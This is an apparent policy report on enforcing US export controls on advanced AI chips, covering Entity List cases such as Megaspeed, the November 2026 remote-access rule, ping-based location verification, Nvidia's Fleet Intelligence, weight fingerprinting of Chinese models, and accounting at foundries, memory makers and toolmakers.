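BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no illicit transfers, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia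 customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Outsiders can't test Megaspeed's claim about the inspections because BIS has published neither its rating of the June 2025 check nor a count of the chips its agents saw.

There are good reasons for a delay. The Justice Department took over the criminal side of the investigation, and prosecutors often prefer not to disturb a suspect too early. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* that Singapore had questioned Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution. His government is still investigating Megaspeed.

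BIS doesn't need proof of a crime to list a company, and the risk it cited when it listed Megaspeed in 2026 was one it had begun investigating in 2024. It could have acted earlier, since it added other companies to the list in September 2025. After October 2025 it listed nobody for more than a year, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It listed Megaspeed about two weeks after press reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the company famous. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation for the delay, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained publicly that Megaspeed was not yet on the list.

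The case gives little reason to expect that a site visit will lead to action. The most useful step may have been the request for Nvidia's sales records, which came before anyone visited the site. Nvidia's decision had limited effect because it could not by itself stop a reseller from supplying Megaspeed with servers. Only the government could restrict everyone who sells American goods, and it waited until the political pressure to act had become very strong.

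### The rule of November 2026

A BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It withdraws the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, which BIS never enforced, and tightens controls on chip factories. Two other parts of the rule are more relevant to site checks.

The first part covers data centres that provide computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to send controlled AI chips to such a data centre if it knows that the centre provides these companies with more than BIS's threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

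An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the news site TechCrunch calculated about 750 chips. With the faster B200, a data centre would reach the limit at about 330 chips.

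BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by renting out 400 H100s in each of two buildings that are networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content to customers, as online shops do, is exempt if the required reports are filed.

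Under the second part, exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. A similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

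The destination requirement is probably the more useful one for inspection, because BIS learns the buyer and intended destination from the licence application. Officers can then visit the site before the chips leave to see whether it has the power and cooling for the order. BIS can also attach conditions to the licence. But it made only 54 pre-licence checks in 2025, and it will need many more people to visit even the larger buyers in six more countries.

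The data-centre requirement relies mainly on suppliers, who must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls those customers. Holland & Knight warns that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers are expected to keep records of these checks.

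Suppose a new company in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and passes the computing power to its parent company in China. The rule covers this arrangement, but detecting it requires the server maker to ask the data centre about its customers, the data centre to ask the Singaporean company who controls it, and the company to answer truthfully. BIS receives no regular measurement of who is using the chips, and a visiting officer would see only 125 servers running normally.

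Making suppliers responsible is still sensible. They have far more staff than BIS and a commercial relationship with the buyer, and the presumption of knowledge gives them a strong reason not to accept vague answers. It should deter careless suppliers, but would do much less in a case like Super Micro's, where the supplier's senior people allegedly helped prepare false documents about the end user.

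The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had asked Congress for a law to extend its powers. BIS now argues that some of this remote access has been forbidden since 2023, and companies that relied on the old advice are likely to contest that. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

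Host governments could supply some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then check whether the two figures matched. A site that reported importing 5,000 H100s should draw several megawatts when the chips are busy, and a much lower figure would be a good reason to visit. Even if the figures matched, they would not show who was renting the chips.

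## Verifying a chip's location from a distance, 2024–2026

An officer who visits a data centre sees its chips only on the day of the visit. Some researchers want to check the same chips remotely and far more often, by sending each one a message over the internet and timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is near the computer that sent the message.

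### Timing the reply

Supporters call this ping-based location verification. It depends on trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places and on chips that can prove their identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, who says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary cryptographic key.

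A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the result. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce. Because the number was unpredictable, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance. The landmark then works out how far away the chip could be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

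If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 10 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so the chip can be no more than 3,000 km away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to 2,000 km.

The chip is probably much closer than that. Cables rarely run straight, routers hold messages up, and the chip needs time to sign its answer, but the landmark has to treat all the delay as possible travel. The result is a circle on the map with the chip somewhere inside it. Replies to several landmarks give overlapping circles and a smaller area, but still not an address. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.)

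For export controls, it can be enough to know which region a chip is in. Johor, in southern Malaysia, is next to Singapore, while the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. That rules out Hainan, and a chip in Johor should easily reply that quickly. A 20-millisecond reply would leave Hainan possible. The landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to where buyers say they will put the chips.

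An operator can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. If a smuggler uses a relay in Johor to forward the landmark's messages to a chip in Shanghai, the detour adds time and makes the chip appear farther away. An internet address is much easier to disguise. The Vanguard's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at addresses registered in China. Lava warned that a relay could have routed traffic through China from hardware elsewhere.

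A smuggler could get around the timing check too, by extracting a chip's secret key and having another machine answer for it. IAPS also warns about dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no other traffic. A reply over dark fibre arrives sooner than one over the public internet, so a landmark that estimated distance from typical internet delays would place the chip too close. Using the speed of light instead avoids this error but enlarges the circle in which the chip could be.

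Satellite positioning is precise to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But its signals may not reach indoors, and IAPS notes that someone can fake them with equipment costing about $200. A chip could also report nearby mobile phone masts or wifi routers, but it would need an antenna, and these signals aren't secure either.

Researchers have demonstrated the ping method on H100s, with landmarks running on Google's ordinary cloud service. IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a larger IAPS estimate, in which placing landmarks near the world's major data centres would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so the $1 million estimate probably assumes a smaller network or existing servers.

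### CSET's comparison with visits

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared pings with the alternatives in a 2026 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained their findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

One review covered five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes pings as well as satellite and network methods. The criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also too inaccurate or too hard to verify.

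A video inspection would fail because the owner chooses what the camera shows. A physical inspection deserves its pass mark only if inspectors also test the machines, because replicas like those in the Super Micro case could fool anyone who just looks.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what pings and visits would cost and how many diverted chips each method could be expected to detect. Visits did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

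By a rough calculation, pings can check far more chips than visits can for the same money. If a visit costs $10,000 in staff time and travel, the $12.5 million needed to run the largest landmark network for a year would pay for 1,250 visits, fewer than BIS already makes annually. The landmarks could contact every participating chip daily, and adding another thousand chips would cost very little. Visits would have to be much cheaper or much better targeted to be as cost-effective.

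The 10 million scenarios all come from one model, so if its assumptions about how smugglers would respond to pings are wrong, running more scenarios won't correct the error. Counting chips per dollar also leaves out part of what a site visit provides. An inspector can read contracts, question the staff and notice that a supposed cloud company has no customers, none of which can be learned from a ping's round-trip time.

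In its summary on the page *export controls*, CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably be a ping system supplemented by small numbers of physical inspections. Feldgoise considers visits especially useful for following up leads. He also recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. Pings would flag chips outside their intended locations and make smugglers spend money on evasion, though he says it is impossible to know how much smuggling those costs would deter.

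### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a location check only if it has power and a network connection, so chips in a warehouse, on a ship or in a switched-off server cannot respond. The operator of a Chinese data centre can also block the landmarks' messages, and a large cluster can train a model without an outside connection. A smuggled chip is therefore more likely to give no response than one that places it in China.

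Officials would then have to work out why a chip didn't respond. The cause could also be a power cut, a repair, a new firewall or a delay in finishing the buyer's building. If 100,000 chips take part and 2 per cent fail to respond in a given week for innocent reasons, a stolen batch of 800 would be hard to notice among those 2,000 failures. But the innocent failures should be scattered over many sites and mostly end within days. If 800 chips sold to one customer stop responding in the same week and are still not responding a month later, BIS has good reason to ask questions or send an officer.

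Location pings work only if someone knows which chips should answer them. IAPS suggests combining pings with a central register of each chip's serial number, buyer and location. The register could start from the manufacturer's sales records, so the buyer would not control the list officials check against, which is an advantage over an inspection that begins with the buyer's own declaration. But the register would need updating at each resale, and a dishonest reseller could enter a false destination.

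A timed reply to a ping, like a count of the racks, does not reveal who is using the chip (Hoefer, 2025, *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*). Pings therefore do almost nothing to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Security, privacy and trust

Hoefer also argues that location features would harm honest owners. They would give hackers a new target and could broadcast the positions of sensitive sites, and lawful companies would pay for a system that smugglers evaded. He adds that proxies can reroute simple pings, which is true, but a proxy can't shorten the round-trip time of an authenticated ping.

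The security objection is stronger. Any software that answers outside messages can contain a flaw, and a central register of the world's AI chips would be valuable to a spy, especially if it listed street addresses. A single reply leaks less because the method is imprecise. Learning that a chip is within 500 km of Singapore doesn't help anyone find the building.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a location requirement, responds to privacy concerns by saying that the software would not reveal what models the chips are training or what data they are processing. It also points out that chip operators already track each processor's power use and temperature. IAPS describes the system as a way for owners to make checkable claims about where their chips are, rather than a way to spy on them.

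TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. A ping needs neither a backdoor nor a way to turn the chip off. But the suspicion isn't absurd, because IAPS itself discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location nobody could verify. A foreign buyer may accept the first version of the software but worry about a later one.

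CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. If buyers saw tracked chips as unsafe, some might turn to Huawei, although Transformer judged Huawei's chips far behind in quality and scale. IAPS argues that reliable location checks could instead help trade by reducing the need for countrywide bans or licence requirements. A Malaysian company that now needs an American licence might well prefer a daily location check, but only if Washington relaxed the licence requirement in return.

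### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The legislation would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" and exporters to report evidence of diversion. The original bill allowed 180 days for adding the mechanism.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition of a mechanism, which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Site visits are therefore one of several options from which Commerce would choose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is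 Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals.

Those options differ greatly in strength. A buyer who signed a false end-user statement can also sign a false attestation. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. She is right about the wording. The bill would let Commerce order surprise visits or pings, but also much weaker checks, and the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

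The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software strongly suggest that the basic technique is feasible, but running it reliably across millions of chips, against people trying to defeat it, is still largely untested.

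By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval the act needed had agreed to keep it in the final text with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for over half a century.

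### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had already built much of what a ping system would need. In December 2025 the press reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

Fleet Intelligence installs a small program on the customer's servers to collect data about the chips and send it to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Only the two newer generations get cryptographic confirmation that the hardware is genuine, so a report from a Hopper chip is easier to doubt.

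Nvidia then made the program compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software was still voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

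The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that overseas buyers of Nvidia GPUs will have to provide location information for US government audits. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, so its programme will resemble the combination that CSET recommends. The company has not given a start date or said exactly how it will verify locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalty for refusing.

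Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement, but the companies that enrol first are likely to be those with the least to hide. Nvidia can pressure others to enrol by refusing to sell to them, but a shell company that buys servers through a reseller may never deal with Nvidia. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it is checking, so BIS would need access to the underlying records, including the list of chips that have stopped responding.

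### Traces in published model weights

All these methods are meant to locate a particular chip. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, instead looked for evidence of restricted chips in the AI models that Chinese companies had published. His Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, identified Blackwell traces in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

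A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before training, software sets them to seemingly random values calculated from a number called a seed. A graphics processor divides this work among parallel workers, and the arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 workers fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The same seed therefore produces a different pattern of starting values on a different type of chip.

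Training overwrites most of the pattern, but weights for symbols that never appeared in the training data can keep their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving values. Two of the six models matched a layout with 148 processing units, as in Nvidia's B200 and B300, and the other four matched one with 152, as in the GB200 and GB300. The companies' earlier models matched Hopper chips.

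He also ran the calculation on real hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to the Russian report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A rented GB200 matched all 13 rows tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 other models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

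The matches are too strong to be coincidences. DePue calculated that the best accidental match in his search should reach about 8 standard deviations, and the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385. The only alternative he found is an AMD chip, also restricted, with half or more of its units switched off. He ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the rest.

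Outside confirmation of DePue's results is more limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that DePue credits unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic with checking them. DePue has published his code, but Soha cites an analysis of 14 November which found that the public files lacked data for two of the six models and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Since anyone can download the weights and rent a B300, the central claim should be fairly easy to confirm or refute.

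If it holds up, it shows what type of chip created the starting values, but the training could have taken place on other hardware. DePue assumed that the same chips did both when he estimated the numbers involved. His best estimates for five training runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwell chips, while some news reports gave a total of about 12,000.

The trace also does not show where the chips were. A company in Beijing could have created the weights on smuggled chips in its own building or on rented ones in Malaysia, and the file would look the same. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that renting Blackwell chips abroad was apparently legal when the six models came out. The trace is therefore not evidence of a crime, and DePue himself says that it does not establish whether anyone violated export controls.

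An investigator could still use the pattern as a lead, much as nuclear inspectors use an unexpected uranium particle. A company that claims to have only Hopper chips would need to explain a Blackwell pattern in its new model. The method is less useful for Hopper chips, because the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, leaves the same pattern as the H100. It also works only on models with published weights, and now that DePue has explained it, a developer can avoid leaving the pattern by generating the starting values on a different processor.

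## Dies, memory and tools: accounting for chips at the factory

Inspectors who wanted to count AI chips at the source would have few sites to visit, because nearly all advanced chips pass through a handful of factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to its customers' designs, produced over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS. End-use checks and location pings begin after a chip has left its maker, when it could be in any of thousands of buildings.

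### From wafer to server

Nvidia designs its AI chips and sends each design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's. Some dies have defects, so a test machine touches each one with fine probes and records the positions of the working dies. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging company joins the working dies to their memory.

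| Step | Main companies | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Making the wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Wafers started, finished and scrapped |
| Testing the dies | The foundry or a testing company | Working and failed dies, by position on each wafer |
| Making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Finished stacks, by customer |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Dies and memory stacks received, packages shipped |
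| Assembling servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Super Micro | Boards and servers, by serial number |

The companies already make most of these counts for their own purposes. A customer who pays for wafers wants to know how many dies work, and a packager has to account for any memory it ruins. Inspectors would mainly need access to the records and a way to check that they haven't been falsified. Dies are hardest to track between wafer testing and packaging, when each is a bare piece of silicon weighing about 1.5 grams.

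### Sophgo's order

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC in an Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator sold by the Chinese company Huawei. The United States had restricted Huawei's supply of chips since 2020, so TSMC needed a licence to supply Huawei.

The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the United States later put the company on its Entity List. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Tweakers, a Dutch technology site, relayed a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay a fine of $1 billion or more.

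According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If a wafer had room for 60 of these dies and every one worked, making them would have taken over 33,000 wafers. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, also spoke of "millions of chips" in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology policy.

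Nobody had hidden the factory or the production run. TSMC knew how many wafers it had processed, how many dies had passed their tests and which customer had paid for them. An inspector could have confirmed all these figures. But TSMC apparently did not know where the dies went after Sophgo took delivery. The machine shop in Malaysia that supplied the Khan network was in a similar position, although TSMC had far more reason to recognise its product.

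Asking Sophgo what it had done with the dies might have exposed the scheme earlier. A company that takes delivery of 2 million large dies should be able to show the finished processors or name the customers who bought them, and sales on that scale would have made Sophgo one of the world's larger suppliers of AI chips. UN inspectors in Iraq asked the same kind of question about 39 tonnes of growth media. Instead, the evidence against Sophgo came from outside any inspection system, when somebody bought a product and took it apart.

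### The foundry due-diligence rule

Guidance from 2023 gave foundries a warning sign to look for. A chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, probably needed a licence for China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained why this had not been enough. A chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance limit, and a customer can lie about performance. The foundry may be unable to check because its contract can forbid it to analyse the design file, and even an engineer who reads the file may struggle to work out the chip's speed.

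A customer can also order modest dies and have another company combine them. The rule estimates the number of transistors on a die from two things a foundry knows:

transistors ≈ transistors per square millimetre × die area

A 500 mm² die with 50 million transistors per square millimetre has about 25 billion transistors, half the old warning level of 50 billion. Two of these dies in one package reach that level, but a foundry that ships bare dies sees only the count for each die.

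The rule, which companies had to follow from 31 January 2025, therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager must presume that any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology or better is a controlled data-centre chip. (Foundries name each generation of their technology in nanometres, and a lower number means smaller transistors.) In its original form, the rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

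- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or counts as "authorized". The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside those embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
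- One of about two dozen approved packaging companies makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on their authorized designers, including the products and quantities sold. For each designer, they complete a questionnaire with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether the buyer seems to be paying too much. These reports are the closest American equivalent to a nuclear operator's ledger. But foundries do not have to file them for approved designers, which include the largest, and packagers do not file a matching report of the dies they receive.

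For more than a year it was unclear whether the rule applied. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the Biden administration's worldwide chip-licensing plan, to which the rule was closely tied. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that this had left doubt about whether TSMC could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He blamed such shipments for Huawei's supply. McGuire said Commerce had not been enforcing the rule. BIS (2026) moved designers' deadline to apply for approval from April to 31 December 2026. Those who apply in time keep authorized status for 180 days after that.

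The November 2026 rule revived the presumption and narrowed the ways around it. The National Law Review explains that the two attestations no longer help designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, several other groups of countries, or the five countries, including Malaysia, that the rule newly subjects to licensing. These designers must be approved or authorized. A foundry now needs a licence to ship data-centre chips to any destination if the designer is neither. Morrison Foerster notes that the affected routes depend on where the designer is located or its parent is headquartered, so moving a subsidiary to Singapore does not help a Chinese company.

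The change affects much more than AI chips. TSMC could previously clear a Chinese smartphone chip by packaging it and counting its transistors. Now, McGuire said, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi needs a licence to have TSMC make a 3-nanometre phone processor. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as authorized either, according to Holland & Knight, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the change also affects Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, because they had used the attestations to process orders from third countries quickly.

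Within days, TSMC had paused several shipments while it checked its customers, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed this.

Under these terms Sophgo could not have placed its order without a licence. A front company might still succeed if it registered in a friendly country and hid its Chinese owner well enough to pass as an authorized designer, but only until the application period ends and BIS has to vet each designer itself. The rule gives little protection against diversion further down the supply chain. Nvidia is an approved designer, and the servers in the Super Micro case contained legitimately manufactured chips.

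### Memory and the stockpile problem

A die for a large AI accelerator is of limited use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the United States controls that too. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced these controls in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering memory, manufacturing tools and related software. The rule also applies to some foreign-made goods, which is essential because the HBM makers SK Hynix and Samsung are Korean.

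Buyers anticipated the controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory. The rule took effect on 2 December, but some provisions did not require compliance until 31 December, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

An H100 uses five memory stacks, so a million stockpiled stacks would be enough for 200,000 H100s. A buyer can also combine stockpiled memory with dies obtained years later. If inspectors tried to balance China's memory supply against its output of accelerators, they would need to know how much memory it had stockpiled at the start. They would face the same difficulty as inspectors returning to Iran's store of rotors.

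The United States also wants to stop China from making its own HBM, which is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It restricts the supply of tools to factories that make advanced DRAM, but its definition of "advanced" initially missed some of them. BIS had taken the dimensions from an industry roadmap, and real chips of the same generation had larger memory cells. In December, an inspector could have measured the chips in one of those factories accurately and correctly reported that the factory fell outside the controls. Six weeks after setting the original limits, BIS raised the limit on cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density threshold from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre.

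### Tools and their parts

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces dies for Huawei in its own factories, so accounting at TSMC will not reveal them. The main way to limit this production is to control the chipmaking machines. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) names the American suppliers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

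Chipmaking machines are much easier to count than dies. Each can weigh many tonnes and cost millions of dollars, and its maker usually installs it and supplies spare parts for years. But many were already in China when the restrictions began. Applied Materials lawfully sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of equipment between 2016 and September 2020, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026).

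When BIS then required a licence for exports to SMIC, Applied Materials began sending partly built machines and parts from Massachusetts to its Korean subsidiary. Staff there finished and tested the machines and shipped them to SMIC. The company argued that the work in Korea had turned them into foreign products outside US jurisdiction. BIS disagreed, because production had begun in the United States and nearly all the parts had come from there. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* counts 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, involving about $126 million of equipment. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million, the legal maximum.

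Neither factory was secret, and the company's records showed where the machines were going. The dispute was over whether a machine shipped across a border in pieces still counts as the same machine. Nuclear suppliers had struggled with a similar question when they tried to define "component".

Smaller parts are even harder to account for. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026) describes how the Shanghai affiliate of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged for Chinese suppliers to deliver 884 items to SMIC. The items, worth about $2.8 million in total or roughly $3,200 each, included flowmeters, pressure transmitters and devices that protect machines from voltage dips. All were in the least restricted category of American goods and needed a licence only because SMIC was the customer. They were already in China, so no customs officer would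 have seen them on their way to the factory. Exyte reported the transfers itself.

### The approved factories in China

For several years, the United States treated the Chinese factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC as trusted sites. Their validated end-user status let suppliers send them controlled tools, materials and spare parts without a licence for each shipment (TechRepublic, *US Tightens Chip Controls, Revokes TSMC’s China Export Privileges*, 2025).

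In return, the factories accepted conditions that resemble those at a declared nuclear site. An applicant had to disclose its ownership and describe how it would keep records. It could use the goods only at its own eligible facilities unless BIS authorised a transfer, and it had to let US officials review its compliance on site. The terms covered what came into the factory and how the company used it, but did not create an account of every chip that left.

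The incentive to comply was strong because chip factories constantly need parts. According to Liu, Samsung made 30 per cent of its NAND chips, which keep data when the power is off, in China. SK Hynix made about 37 per cent of its NAND and 35 per cent of its DRAM there.

In 2025 BIS decided to end the arrangement, which it described as a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. TSMC's authorisation for its Nanjing factory ended on 31 December. The Daily Star's *US limits TSMC chipmaking tool shipments to China* (2025) reports that BIS planned to license supplies for existing operations but not for expansion or better technology. According to SoylentNews, BIS soon replaced the old status with annual licences for the three companies. Officials can at least use each yearly application to compare the parts a factory requests with the machines it has.

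### What two points of yield can hide

Suppose inspectors were allowed to audit a foundry. They would start with the wafers and calculate how many working dies it should have produced:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. A run of 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each produces 600,000 dies. If the foundry declares a yield of 68 per cent, it should have 408,000 working dies and 192,000 rejects. If the true yield was 70 per cent, there were 420,000 working dies, and somebody could have removed 12,000 without creating a discrepancy in the declared totals. That is enough for 1,500 servers with eight chips each.

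Inspectors could not distinguish a yield of 68 per cent from one of 70 per cent by estimating what the yield should be. In a simple model, the yield of a die with an area of 8 cm² is e^(−8D), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A yield of 68 per cent implies about 0.048 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of 70 per cent about 0.045. The difference is fewer than three defects per wafer, which ordinary variation between batches can easily exceed.

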